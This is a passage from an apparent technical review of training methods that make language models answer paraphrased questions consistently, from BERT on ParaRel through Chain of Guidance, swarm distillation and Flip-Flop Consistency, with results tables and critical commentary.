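The experiment used BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT. Elazar and colleagues drew their three training relations at random from those that don't involve places. T-REx contains many relations about places, and a model trained on birthplaces, for example, might have learned something about cities that helped it with places of death. The researchers used three more relations to choose λ from 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and to select the best version of the model, then tested it on the remaining 25. The test therefore measured transfer to new relations, but as in training, the sentences came from ParaRel, the facts from T-REx and the answers from a list.

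All figures are averages over the 25 test relations.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for each relation | 24.4% | 100% | 24.4% |
| BERT-base before training | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Full method | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Without the consistency loss | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Consistency loss over the whole vocabulary | 46.5% | 62.0% | 31.1% |
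| Without the language-modelling loss | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |

The full method raised consistency by 5.8 points and consistent accuracy by 5.9, but accuracy by only 1.8. Most of the benefit was therefore in facts that BERT could already produce under some wording. Of the facts BERT answered correctly under the original pattern, it also answered roughly 60% correctly under all the other patterns before training, and roughly 70% after.

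The improvement looks larger when compared with the baseline that ignores the subject of the question. BERT-base beat that baseline on consistent accuracy by 2.9 points, and the trained model beat it by 8.8. But the trained model still gave different answers to the two patterns in more than a third of pairs.

Elazar and colleagues found the improvements over BERT-base statistically significant using McNemar's test, which is based on the cases where two models' results differ. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference between these two models on these facts. The test doesn't measure how much the result would vary if they repeated the training, and they report no repeat runs, so differences of about a point between rows of the table may not mean much. Consistency also varied widely across relations, with a standard deviation of 23 points for the trained model.

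### Where the gain came from

Without the consistency loss, which penalises disagreement, language modelling on ParaRel sentences still raised BERT's consistency from 58.2% to 60.9%, nearly half of the full gain. It accounted for a larger share of the gains in the other two scores, with 3.6 of the 5.9 points in consistent accuracy and 1.3 of the 1.8 points in accuracy.

One explanation is that BERT adapted to the task. It had learned from running text, and a few thousand short factual sentences may have been enough to train it to fill the blank with a fact about the subject. Other work from 2021 supports this. In *Prompt Tuning or Fine-Tuning*, Fichtel, Kalo and Balke (2021) found that fine-tuning a language model on facts from a small number of relations was enough for it to retrieve facts well. *An Empirical Study on Few-shot Knowledge Probing for Pretrained Language Models* (2021) reports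 that even 10 or 20 example facts can strongly improve retrieval.

The candidate list already excluded words like "tv", so getting used to the task must involve more than learning to avoid them. It may partly mean getting used to ParaRel's style. Hagström and colleagues later found that awkward English in some patterns affects consistency scores, and training on similar sentences might make a model less sensitive to it. That would raise the score on ParaRel without helping much with questions people ask in normal English.

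The training may also have made BERT rely more on the subject. When Elazar and colleagues plotted BERT-large's internal representations of sentences about capitals, the points mostly grouped by wording rather than by place. But across relations, the strength of this grouping had almost no correlation with the consistency of BERT's answers, so this grouping alone doesn't explain the inconsistency.

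Newman (2021), in *P-Adapters*, provides some indirect evidence that the subject is important. P-Adapters are small networks placed just after the layer where BERT converts words into numbers, and they turn the user's wording into a learned prompt. They raised consistency by 36 to 50 points over ordinary prompts, and Newman concludes that access to the original wording, particularly the subject, was a significant factor. These gains are far larger than those of Elazar and colleagues, but the two methods were trained and tested differently, so we can't conclude from the gains which is better.

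Adding the consistency loss to language modelling raised consistency by 3.1 points and consistent accuracy by 2.3. Nearly all of the gain in consistent accuracy depended on restricting the loss to candidate answers. When the loss covered the whole vocabulary, consistent accuracy was 31.1%, almost the same as without the loss. This makes sense because different ordinary words can fit the blank in two good paraphrases. For example, "TV" is a natural ending for a sentence about where a programme aired, but less so for one about which network owns it. Making the probabilities of such words match doesn't help the model learn the fact. The restriction also makes training more like the test, which uses candidate lists too, but it isn't available for chat models that answer in free text.

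Dropping the language-modelling loss had the largest effect. Consistency rose to 80.8%, the highest of any version of BERT in the experiment, but accuracy fell to 16.9% and consistent accuracy to 9.1%. Always giving the most common answer would have been more accurate. Elazar and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, meaning that the new training erased what the model had learned before, and conclude that the language-modelling loss protects against it.

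The result also looks like partial collapse, which the consistency loss alone doesn't prevent. We can't tell how far any collapse went without seeing the individual answers, because a model can be consistent and wrong without giving every subject the same answer. Training covered only three relations, but accuracy fell by nearly 29 points on 25 others.

A model that knows few facts can still have high consistency, even without a consistency loss. Elazar and colleagues also tested versions of RoBERTa trained on very little text. One trained on a million tokens was 37.1% consistent and 11.2% accurate. Another, trained on 100 million tokens, was less consistent (31.5%) but about twice as accurate (22.1%). The first model was also much smaller, so the amount of text may not be the only cause of these differences.

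Later researchers had the same problem. The X-ray model that Sadanandan and Behzadan trained with nearly the same two-sided loss collapsed to "Yes" until they added a penalty for wrong answers. Swarm distillation, which trains a model to agree with its own answers to other prompts, also has to guard against collapse. In all these cases, training needs something besides agreement to keep the answers dependent on the question.

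### No gain on paraphrased SQuAD questions

Elazar and colleagues hoped that making a pretrained model more consistent would also make the systems built on it more consistent, without separate consistency training for each. To test this, they fine-tuned their more consistent BERT on SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Given a paragraph and a question, the model marks the words that answer the question. The new model did about as well as one fine-tuned from ordinary BERT, on both the original questions and reworded ones.

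The reworded questions came from *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing* (Gan and Ng, 2019), which contains two test sets. The first has 1,062 light rewordings, such as "inconsistent with" for "incompatible with". A program wrote them, and two people had to agree that each kept the meaning. For the second, Gan and Ng rewrote 56 questions by hand, using words that appear near a wrong answer in the source paragraph. For example, a model correctly answered 2009 when asked in what year *Doctor Who* began being shown in HDTV, but answered 1963 when asked since what year the show had been televised in HDTV, because 1963 appears right after "televised since" in the paragraph.

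Gan and Ng measured the effect with the F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the right one. BERT's score fell from 90.8 to 87.6 on the light rewordings and from 89.3 to 63.2 on the misleading ones.

These numbers make the null result hard to interpret. Elazar and colleagues give no scores and don't say which of the two sets they used. If it was the first, BERT had only about three points to regain, so a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. If it was the second, one question changes the score by nearly two points.

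Other methods have improved scores on both sets. Gan and Ng made models more robust by retraining them on automatically paraphrased questions. *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* (2022) reports gains over BERT of 1.0 point on the light rewordings and 4.2 on the misleading ones. Both methods trained the model on question answering itself, so their results don't show that consistency in a pretrained model carries over to a new task.

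Training on ParaRel might not help BERT with SQuAD because the tasks differ. ParaRel requires BERT to recall a fact with no text to consult, while SQuAD provides a paragraph containing the answer. The *Doctor Who* error comes from matching words between the question and the paragraph, and training BERT to name the same network for two sentences about *Seinfeld* would not obviously prevent that. Fine-tuning on SQuAD also came last, so it may have overwritten the changes from the earlier training. Elazar and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other, and they wrote that more research was needed to show that consistent pretrained models help with other tasks.

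## Fine-tuning on answers selected for agreement

Elazar and colleagues' consistency loss worked best with a list of candidate answers, which chat models don't have. Several later methods choose the answer first instead. Researchers collect a paraphrase set, settle on one answer for all of it, and fine-tune the model to give that answer to each wording. If the wordings are q₁ to qₙ and the chosen answer is a, the loss for the set is

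L = − Σ log P(a | qᵢ),

with the sum running over the wordings.

This loss depends on which answer is chosen. In the car example, one model gives Renault a probability of 0.9 and Nissan 0.1 under both wordings, and the other gives Nissan 0.95 under one wording and 0.6 under the other. If the chosen answer is Nissan, which is correct, their losses are about 4.6 and 0.56, so training corrects the first model's confident error, which the consistency loss did not. If the chosen answer is Renault, the losses are about 0.21 and 3.9, and training pushes the second, better model towards the wrong answer. Collapse is less of a risk, because different questions usually have different chosen answers.

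### Chain of Guidance

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, had GPT-4 choose the answers and then trained two much smaller chat models from Meta on them. Chain of Guidance builds on Ask-to-Choose, the prompting method that Raj and colleagues proposed in 2023. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes four paraphrases of a question from an existing dataset. The prompt demonstrates four techniques: using synonyms, changing word forms, changing the sentence structure and changing conjunctions.
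2. It answers each paraphrase separately.
3. It shortens each answer to a word or two, which makes the options in the next step easier to compare. One of the worked examples in this prompt is false (that people use 10–20% of their brains), but this step only has to shorten answers, not check them.
4. For each paraphrase, it gets a multiple-choice question and picks the option that seems most correct. The options are the different short answers, the dataset's own answer and "don't know".

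The steps raised GPT-4's consistency from 48.2% to 90.0% on TruthfulQA questions with four paraphrases each. Consistency here is the average probability, according to a classifier, that one answer follows from another. Part of the rise is an automatic result of the last step, which makes the model choose every answer from the same short list.

The small training set used 90% of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, which with paraphrases makes about 3,700 question-answer pairs. That left about 82 questions for testing. The large set added 900 questions from HotpotQA (which require combining several facts), 900 from CommonsenseQA and 1,200 from AmbigQA. The students, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, learned to answer without the four steps through either LoRA or full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. The table gives consistency on the held-out questions, measured with the same classifier.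 "Ordinary" means fine-tuning without Chain of Guidance, presumably on the original questions and answers.

| Training | Llama 2, small set | Llama 3, small set | Llama 2, large set | Llama 3, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| LoRA, ordinary | 23.2% | 23.6% | 24.4% | 23.6% |
| LoRA, Chain of Guidance | 26.5% | 27.0% | 27.8% | 30.5% |
| Full, ordinary | 38.8% | 50.1% | 34.5% | 33.3% |
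| Full, Chain of Guidance | 42.1% | 53.1% | 37.4% | 36.5% |

Raj and colleagues report that their models became more than twice as consistent, but ordinary fine-tuning achieved most of the same gain. On the small set, it raised Llama 3's consistency from 21.6% to 50.1%, compared with 53.1% for fine-tuning with Chain of Guidance. Chain of Guidance added about 3 points over ordinary fine-tuning in seven of the eight comparisons and 7 points in the other, which used LoRA on the large set with Llama 3. The 7-point gain is doubtful because the ordinary LoRA model has exactly the same scores on the large set as on the small set, on all three of the paper's main consistency measures, which may be a copying error.

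With full fine-tuning, Chain of Guidance also produced answers slightly less similar to the reference answers than ordinary full fine-tuning did. This was true in all four comparisons, as measured by BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words.

### The teacher's knowledge or its consistency

Most of the benefit depended on using GPT-4 as the teacher. Raj and colleagues tested this by replacing it with weaker models. When Llama 3 8B was trained with LoRA on its own Chain of Guidance answers to the small set, it reached 22.5%, compared with 23.6% for ordinary LoRA and 27.0% with GPT-4 as teacher. On the large set, it reached 25.1% with its own answers and 30.5% with GPT-4's.

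Changing the teacher changed both its knowledge and how well its answers agreed, so GPT-4's knowledge may not be what helped. Even with the prompting steps, Llama 3 8B scored only 48.7% for consistency on TruthfulQA, compared with 90.0% for GPT-4, so much of the Llama model's training data probably consisted of paraphrase sets without an agreed answer. Some models can't follow the multiple-choice prompt at all. When asked to choose the spiciest part of a chilli pepper, Llama 2 13B ignored the options and wrote about capsaicinoids.

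A cleaner test would pair every paraphrase with the dataset's own answer, so that the training answers would agree perfectly and none would come from GPT-4. Raj and colleagues discuss using one fixed answer but report no experiment with it. They argue that it loses nuance, since the answer to a question about the record for running speed might need to include the cheetah's actual speed, while the answer to one about the fastest land animal might not.

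When Llama 2 was fine-tuned with LoRA on the small set, its accuracy based on human labels rose from 49.9% to 52.3% with ordinary data and to 53.1% with Chain of Guidance data. The share of answer pairs in which both answers were right was 32.6% before training, 32.5% with ordinary data and 34.7% with Chain of Guidance data. The test had about 82 questions in five wordings each, so the 0.8-point difference in accuracy between the two kinds of data amounts to about three answers. These results favor Chain of Guidance, but they are weak evidence that it improves either accuracy or consistent accuracy.

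Consistency rose most in the fully fine-tuned models, but nobody labelled their answers, so some of the rise may come from a change in style. Raj and colleagues found that their automatic measures gave low scores to long answers that meant the same as the reference. A model that learns to write shorter answers could therefore score higher without contradicting itself any less.

Full fine-tuning on TruthfulQA alone also clearly raised consistency on the other three datasets, but LoRA made Llama 2 slightly less consistent on them and Llama 3 slightly more. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, Llama 3's score rose from 8.4% to 10.2% with ordinary LoRA and to 13.4% with Chain of Guidance. On prompts with added text meant to derail the model, such as a jailbreak prompt, the score was about the same before training (37.5%) as after (37.1%).

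Full fine-tuning also hurt performance on other tasks more than LoRA did. Scores on the GSM8K maths problems fell significantly, and a large training set tended to make such losses worse. Raj and colleagues conclude that Chain of Guidance is most useful with LoRA, but LoRA's gains barely carried over to new datasets.

AmbigQA could have been used to test directly for collapse, because it contains questions that look alike but have different answers. For example, the question of when *The Simpsons* first aired has the answer April 1987 for the short and December 1989 for the half-hour show. A model that has learned to ignore small changes in wording might give the same date for both. The reported scores only compare answers across paraphrases of the same question, so they wouldn't reveal this.

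### Consistency alignment

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, used the datasets' own answers as targets and reworded only the instructions. Their data came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks, such as classifying the mood of a sentence or writing a title. They trained on 700 tasks and tested on 56 others.

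In the first stage, another language model wrote new wordings of each task's instruction. The researchers paired ten wordings with ten examples per task and fine-tuned on all 70,000 combinations. Their baseline also had 70,000 items, but used one wording and 100 examples per task, so any difference in results comes from trading variety of examples for variety of wording. Ten wordings worked better than one, but 20 or 30 worked less well than ten, because keeping the same total meant using fewer examples of each task.

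The second stage is preference training on the model's own responses, one under each of the ten wordings, which the model also grades. A response earns 0 if it is the wrong type of answer, 1 if the type is right but the answer is wrong, and 2 if both are right. Each response that earned 2 is paired with one that earned less, and the loss for the pair is

max(0, log P(worse) − log P(better)).

If the worse response has a probability of 20% and the better one 10%, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss is zero when the better response is at least as likely as the worse one. The researchers also added a supervised loss on the highest-scoring response.

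Zhao and colleagues describe the grades as self-rewards that require no outside preference data or reward model. But the grading prompt includes the reference answer, so the method still needs labelled data. The grader never compares responses to two wordings of the same prompt. The responses come to agree because training moves them all towards the same reference answer.

For the test, GPT-4 wrote ten wordings of each instruction and judged whether pairs of responses agreed.

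| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reworded instructions | With ranking stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 64.9% | 70.9% | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 79.6% | 80.2% | 82.7% | 83.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.4% | 77.0% | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 71.5% | 75.1% | 75.9% | 81.0% |

Rewording raised scores by 0.8 to 6.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning, and the ranking stage added another 1.2 to 5.5 points. Some of the gain from ranking may come from longer training, since that stage went over the same data three more times. Vicuna 13B, an early open chat model, ended slightly above GPT-4, which scored 83.0%. But Vicuna had trained on 700 tasks from the same collection, so this doesn't show that it is more consistent than GPT-4 in general.

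The ranking stage depends on a good grader. Vicuna 13B's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, was 41.3% after the first stage and 42.8% after the ranking stage. When the original Vicuna did the grading instead of the fine-tuned one, the final score was only 39.6%, lower than before ranking. Grading only for correctness, without checking answer type, gave 41.2%, no better than the first stage alone.

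Zhao and colleagues also compared 100 pairs of responses by hand, choosing cases where the fully trained Vicuna 13B and the original differed. The trained model's response was better in 48 cases and worse in 8. It was fully right in only 44% of this sample, compared with 14% for the original, even though the trained model was consistent about 84% of the time on the whole test.

### RoParQ

Chain of Guidance and consistency alignment train a model to give matching answers. The method in *RoParQ* (November 2025) also trains it to check whether they match. The paper's benchmark takes multiple-choice questions from MMLU, ARC and CommonsenseQA for general knowledge, and from MathQA for maths. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote one paraphrase of every question, so each question has three wordings, including the original.

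Llama-3.1 8B then answered each wording with the options in eight different orders. A wording passed only if all eight answers were right. A question stayed in the benchmark only if one or two of its three wordings passed. This left 10,274 of the 31,610 questions, about a third, and 70% of these became training data.

The consistency measure, XParaCon, starts with the accuracy of each wording of a question. It takes the standard deviation of the three accuracies, averages this spread over all questions, and converts it to a score:

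XParaCon = − log₂(average spread).

Each extra point halves the average spread, so a score of 2 means a spread of 25 percentage points and a score of 3 means 12.5. On the maths questions, Mistral 7B scored higher than Llama-3.1 8B (2.73 against 1.92) despite much lower accuracy (34% against 74%).

During training on general knowledge, the model writes a paraphrase, then the answer, then its reasoning, but for maths the reasoning comes before the answer. All training used LoRA with rank 16. The table converts XParaCon back into the average spread in percentage points, where a lower value means greater consistency.

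| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, general | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, maths | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, general | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, general | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, maths | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

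The spread narrowed in five of the six cases, most for Llama. But the benchmark kept only questions on which Llama had been inconsistent, so almost any change to the model or the prompt would tend to make Llama look more consistent on them. Mistral and Qwen were not used to select the questions, and their general-knowledge spreads narrowed by only 2.0 and 0.7 points. Llama's spread in maths narrowed, but its accuracy fell by more than five points.

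The two groups of models were also tested with different prompts. The fine-tuned models got the new prompt, which tells them to paraphrase the question and check their answer, while the untrained models got an ordinary one, so some of the gain may come from the instructions rather than the training. Testing the untrained models with the new prompt would have separated the two effects, but *RoParQ* reports no such run. The test questions also came from the same four collections as the training questions, and the same two models paraphrased them, so the results are little evidence that the gain would transfer to other kinds of questions.

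### Agreement between an answer and a later judgement

All three of these methods use reference answers somewhere. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) instead used a model's own judgement to select its training data. (A related approach trains on the answer that a model gives most often.) Li and colleagues started from the observation that ChatGPT, in September 2023, answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8 but said "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. They call the first question the generator query and the second the validator query, and they call a model consistent when its two replies agree.

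A model that approves everything would be perfectly consistent by this definition. To rule this out, Li and colleagues varied the expected judgement. For arithmetic, they asked the model for both correct and incorrect answers, so it had to approve some and reject others to be consistent. For factual questions, the model wrote one correct and one misleading answer, such as Walter and John for Bruce Willis's real first name. It then had to pick the correct one from the shuffled pair, where guessing would score 50%.

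The researchers collected both replies to many questions from Alpaca-30B, an early open chat model. They discarded the pairs that conflicted and fine-tuned the model on the rest with LoRA. They then collected new data from the improved model, fine-tuned the original model on that, and repeated the process once more. For the baseline, they fine-tuned on all the pairs, including the conflicting ones.

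The first three columns average results over six tasks, which also include rewriting text in a given style and replying safely to harmful questions. The last three columns cover only the factual questions, which come from a trivia collection called TriviaQA.

| Training | Consistency, all | Answer score, all | Judgement accuracy, all | Consistency, facts | Answer accuracy, facts | Judgement accuracy, facts |
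|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 63.9% | 79.9% | 79.9% | 66.3% | 65.4% |
| Unfiltered | 63.4% | 64.2% | 81.1% | 74.8% | 68.4% | 66.5% |
| Round 1 | 85.9% | 76.4% | 87.2% | 92.8% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Round 2 | 93.0% | 77.5% | 88.3% | 96.8% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
| Round 3 | 94.1% | 73.9% | 88.4% | 96.4% | 67.5% | 69.6% |

Selecting pairs that agreed was essential, since training on unfiltered pairs barely changed consistency. Answers and judgements also improved across the six tasks, without any reference answers. Li and colleagues suggest that replies that agree are more likely to be right, so filtering for agreement also selects better training data. In the third round, however, consistency rose slightly but the average answer score fell by more than three points, mainly because the score on one arithmetic task dropped from 62.5% to 47.5%.

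The filter improved accuracy far less on factual questions. Consistency rose by 16.5 points, but accuracy rose by only 1.2 points, less than with unfiltered training. If both scores cover the same questions, then on at least 29% of them the model after round 3 gave an answer that was marked wrong and then endorsed it. Some of these answers may have been right but worded differently, because the marking required an exact match. Li and colleagues found that accuracy was only 10% higher among factual questions where the replies agreed than among the rest. Checking an answer can reveal a calculation error, but a model that has a fact wrong will probably use the same wrong fact to check its answer.

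The gains in consistency carried over fairly well to new questions. After training on TriviaQA questions, the model's consistency rose from 71.4% to 86.1% on Natural Questions, a separate collection. This gain of 14.7 points is close to the gain on TriviaQA, but training removed about half of the inconsistencies on Natural Questions, compared with more than 80% on TriviaQA. On harmful questions about new topics, consistency rose from 75.3% to 89.9%.

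Li and colleagues also trained on 40 writing styles and tested on 12 others, where consistency rose from 65.9% to 87.1%. They describe the unseen styles as new tasks, but many closely resemble the training styles. For example, the test includes "humorous" and "lighthearted", and the training list includes "witty" and "playful".

Smaller models benefited less. Alpaca-7B became more consistent on both tasks that Li and colleagues tried, but its style-transfer rewrites scored slightly lower after training (59.8%) than before (61.2%). They suspect that the filter doesn't help a weak model because too many of its consistent answers are poor.

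The method may not align answers and judgements at all beyond the top answer. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, "fruit" was the most probable continuation of a sentence about what kind of thing olives are, yet the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. Over many candidate answers, including unlikely ones, the study measured the correlation between how likely the model was to produce each answer and how strongly it endorsed that answer. An adapted version of Li and colleagues' training lowered this correlation from 0.76 to 0.73 on naming categories and from 0.58 to 0.55 on finding synonyms. The adapted version filtered supplied answers instead of the model's own, so it wasn't an exact repeat.

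Rodriguez and colleagues' own method takes two question-answer pairs and trains the model to endorse more strongly the pair whose answer it was more likely to produce. This raised the correlations to 0.94 and 0.77. On synonyms, however, it nearly destroyed the model's ability to produce right answers. A score for how highly the model ranks right answers fell from 17.9 to 0.02 out of 100, although its judgements of proposed answers remained about as accurate.

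## Training on the majority answer without labels

Li and colleagues selected training data by comparing a model's answers with its own later judgements. A model's answers to different wordings of a question can also guide training without reference answers. If most wordings produce the same answer, that answer can serve as a pseudo-label, a stand-in for the correct answer, and the model can be trained to give it for the remaining wordings. An earlier method used the model's answers to each wording as training targets for the others, without counting votes.

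### Swarm distillation

Distillation usually means training one model to imitate another's answers. *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a version called swarm distillation, in which a single model is both teacher and student. The software puts an unlabelled item, such as a pair of sentences, into two differently worded prompts for the same judgement. It draws an answer according to the model's probabilities under the first prompt, then trains the model to give that answer under the second. Over many steps, every prompt is used in both roles.

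Elazar and colleagues needed BERT's original training loss to keep the model accurate. Zhou and colleagues dropped that loss, so nothing in their training objective discouraged collapse. To guard against it, they used LoRA with a rank of 1, which limits how far the model can change, and used Fleiss' kappa to decide when to stop training. Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance with the same formula that Richardson and colleagues use.

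Richardson and colleagues' version fixes the chance level at 0.5, while kappa sets it to the probability that two answers drawn at random from all the model's answers to the dataset would match. Suppose the model's answers match across prompts 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If the model answers "Yes" half the time, the chance level is 0.5 and kappa is 0.9. If it answers "Yes" 97% of the time, the chance level is about 0.94 and kappa is only 0.14. Richardson and colleagues' version would give 0.9 in both cases.

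Zhou and colleagues tested the method on T0, a model with 3 billion weights, using 11 datasets in which the model picks an answer from a fixed list. Accuracy, computed by averaging the probabilities across all prompts, rose on nine of the datasets. The largest gain was from 64.6% to 75.2% on RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Training on MNLI, another dataset for the same task, worked just as well (75.5%).

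Average kappa rose from 0.384 to 0.440, but agreement and accuracy sometimes moved in opposite directions. On the first round of ANLI, which has the same kind of questions as RTE but harder, accuracy rose by 3.8 points while kappa fell from 0.221 to 0.145. On WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to, kappa rose from 0.255 to 0.462 while accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.3%. A version of the model from earlier in the WSC training run did better than the untrained model, but finding it required labels because it couldn't be identified using kappa.

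Some of the gains also depended little on agreement between wordings. As a control, the researchers trained each prompt only on its own answers. This barely changed accuracy on RTE (64.9%), but on COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, it raised accuracy from 78.0% to 82.3%, close to the 82.7% reached with swarm distillation.

The method did worse on open-ended requests. For *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a chat benchmark and checked them by hand. They then trained three Llama 2 chat models with swarm distillation on 10,000 other prompts and their paraphrases. The scores below estimate the percentage of cases in which a GPT-4 judge would prefer the model's response to one from GPT-4. The spread is the standard deviation across wordings.

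| Model | Average wording | Worst wording | Best wording | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.5 → 19.3 | 5.4 → 3.9 | 43.5 → 40.3 | 13.3 → 12.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.0 → 22.1 | 4.8 → 6.0 | 52.1 → 47.8 | 16.3 → 14.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.2 → 26.4 | 9.4 → 8.0 | 54.9 → 50.2 | 15.6 → 14.8 |

The spread narrowed for all three models, but mainly because responses to the best wordings got worse. Responses to the worst wording improved only for the 13B model.

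### Averaging good and bad wordings

Hejabi and colleagues offer an explanation for this loss. They prove that if every wording is equally likely to be the teacher, swarm distillation pulls the answer distribution for each wording towards the average across all wordings, which gives bad wordings as much weight as good ones.

Suppose that three of five wordings of the question about *Seinfeld* give NBC, the right answer, a probability of 0.55 and ABC 0.45. The other two give NBC 0.05 and ABC 0.95. The average probability of NBC is (3 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.05) / 5 = 0.35, so training all five wordings to match the average teaches the model to prefer ABC, although most of them started with the right answer. Training on an average can also lower the probability of the right answer without changing the top answer, as when a wording that gives NBC 0.9 is trained towards a target of 0.6.

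Cao and colleagues instead suspect that the models overfitted to their own outputs, which may be noisier or worse than their original training data. Another of their experiments favours this view. They had each model, without fine-tuning it, write a response by averaging its next-token probabilities over all the wordings. This raised the average score of the 7B model from 19.5 to 22.4 and of the 70B model from 29.2 to 31.4, but lowered the 13B model's from 24.0 to 17.3. Averaging was therefore better than a typical single wording for two of the three models, so a bad target probably isn't the main reason training hurt those two.

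### How Flip-Flop Consistency works

Flip-Flop Consistency replaces the average with a vote. The method dates from October 2025, and Hejabi and colleagues published a revised version in July 2026. Like Zhou and colleagues, they work with questions that have a fixed list of answers. The model's most probable answer to each wording of a question counts as one vote. An answer becomes the pseudo-label only if it gets more than half of the votes.

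With five wordings, an answer needs three votes to become the pseudo-label. Training therefore includes a question whose answers split 3–1–1 but skips one whose answers split 2–2–1. Swarm distillation would train on both questions.

The main loss is the same as in fine-tuning on a chosen answer, averaged over the wordings, but the target is the answer the model gives most often. In the *Seinfeld* example, the model answers NBC for three of the five wordings, so it is trained to answer NBC for all five. The two wordings it answered differently contribute about three quarters of the loss.

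The method also divides the wordings into two groups by confidence. For each wording that voted for the pseudo-label, the software computes a margin, which is the log-probability of the pseudo-label minus that of the next most probable answer. The wordings with the largest margins form the confident group, which the researchers cap at between two and seven wordings, depending on the dataset. The second group contains the wordings that gave other answers and any majority voters excluded by the cap. With a cap of two and a 3–1–1 vote, two of the majority voters are in the confident group, and the third joins the two wordings that gave other answers.

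A KL penalty then pulls the second group towards the average of the confident group. This penalty gets stronger as the gap grows between the probabilities the two groups give the pseudo-label. Another penalty pulls the confident wordings towards that same average, which is safer than the one in swarm distillation because it excludes every wording that led to a different answer.

The votes and margins lead to three cases:

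| Votes from five wordings | Training |
|---|---|
| 2–2–1, or any other split without a majority | None |
| 5–0, with a typical margin above a set threshold | Pseudo-label loss, and all five wordings move towards their average |
| 5–0 with smaller margins, 4–1, 3–2 or 3–1–1 | Pseudo-label loss, the confident wordings move towards their average, and the others move towards the confident group |

### Results on 11 datasets

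Hejabi and colleagues used the same 11 datasets as Zhou and colleagues, with 4 to 15 prompts for each, and trained Qwen2.5-3B with LoRA. They measured agreement between pairs of prompts, as in ParaRel. Instead of accuracy, they report F1, which is computed here for each label rather than from shared words as for SQuAD. For the label "Yes", for example, it combines the share of the model's "Yes" answers that are right with the share of the true "Yes" items that the model labels "Yes". A model that never answers "Yes" has an F1 of zero for that label, however many "No" items it gets right.

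The table averages the published results over the 11 datasets. The spread is the standard deviation of F1 across prompts.

| Training | Agreement | F1 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 47.5 | 10.0 |
| Swarm distillation | 66.5% | 48.9 | 9.6 |
| Pseudo-label loss alone | 78.5% | 55.9 | 7.0 |
| Full Flip-Flop Consistency | 78.5% | 56.5 | 6.7 |

The full method raised agreement by 11.62 points and F1 by 8.94, while the pseudo-label loss alone raised them by 11.68 and 8.36. The confidence groups and their penalties therefore did not improve average agreement, but they raised F1 by about 0.6 points and slightly reduced the spread. More than two thirds of the F1 difference came from two datasets, HellaSwag and the third round of ANLI. On the latter, agreement was 3.7 points lower with the full method than with the pseudo-label loss alone.

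A difference of half a point of F1 means little here, because the researchers report only one result per dataset and don't measure how much it would vary between training runs. They also set seven parameters of the full method separately for each dataset. Nearly all of the measured benefit comes from training on the majority answer, so the simpler loss seems the better starting point for anyone repeating this work.

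Hejabi and colleagues describe the method as unsupervised, and its losses use no labels, but they chose the parameters and the final version of each model by F1 on up to 1,000 labelled questions per dataset. Zhou and colleagues tuned their settings on labelled questions from a single dataset and decided without labels when to stop training, which led to the drop on WSC. A user with no labels might do worse than these results suggest.

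The full method also improved Llama-3.2-3B, raising agreement by an average of 14.21 points and F1 by 7.98. F1 improved on 9 of the 11 datasets and agreement on 10. On WinoGrande, another test of what a pronoun refers to, F1 rose from 52.2 to 66.8 and agreement from 80.9% to 98.9%. Both scores fell slightly on RTE.

### New datasets and new prompts

To test transfer, Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen separately on eight of the eleven datasets and tested each trained model on the other ten, which gives 80 pairs. F1 rose in 74 pairs and agreement rose in 64. Averaged over all 80 pairs, F1 rose by 7.6 points and agreement by 7.5. The F1 gain is close to the 8.9 points from training and testing on the same dataset, but the agreement gain is about a third smaller than the corresponding 11.6 points.

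The averages somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the researchers excluded the three datasets where training had worked badly (CB, WSC and WiC) as sources, though they kept them as targets. Some pairs are also closely related, since three of the datasets are successive rounds of ANLI and RTE contains the same kind of question. Still, many pairs involve quite different tasks. The best source for F1 was COPA, which has only 300 training questions. Training on it raised F1 on the other datasets by an average of 11.8 points.

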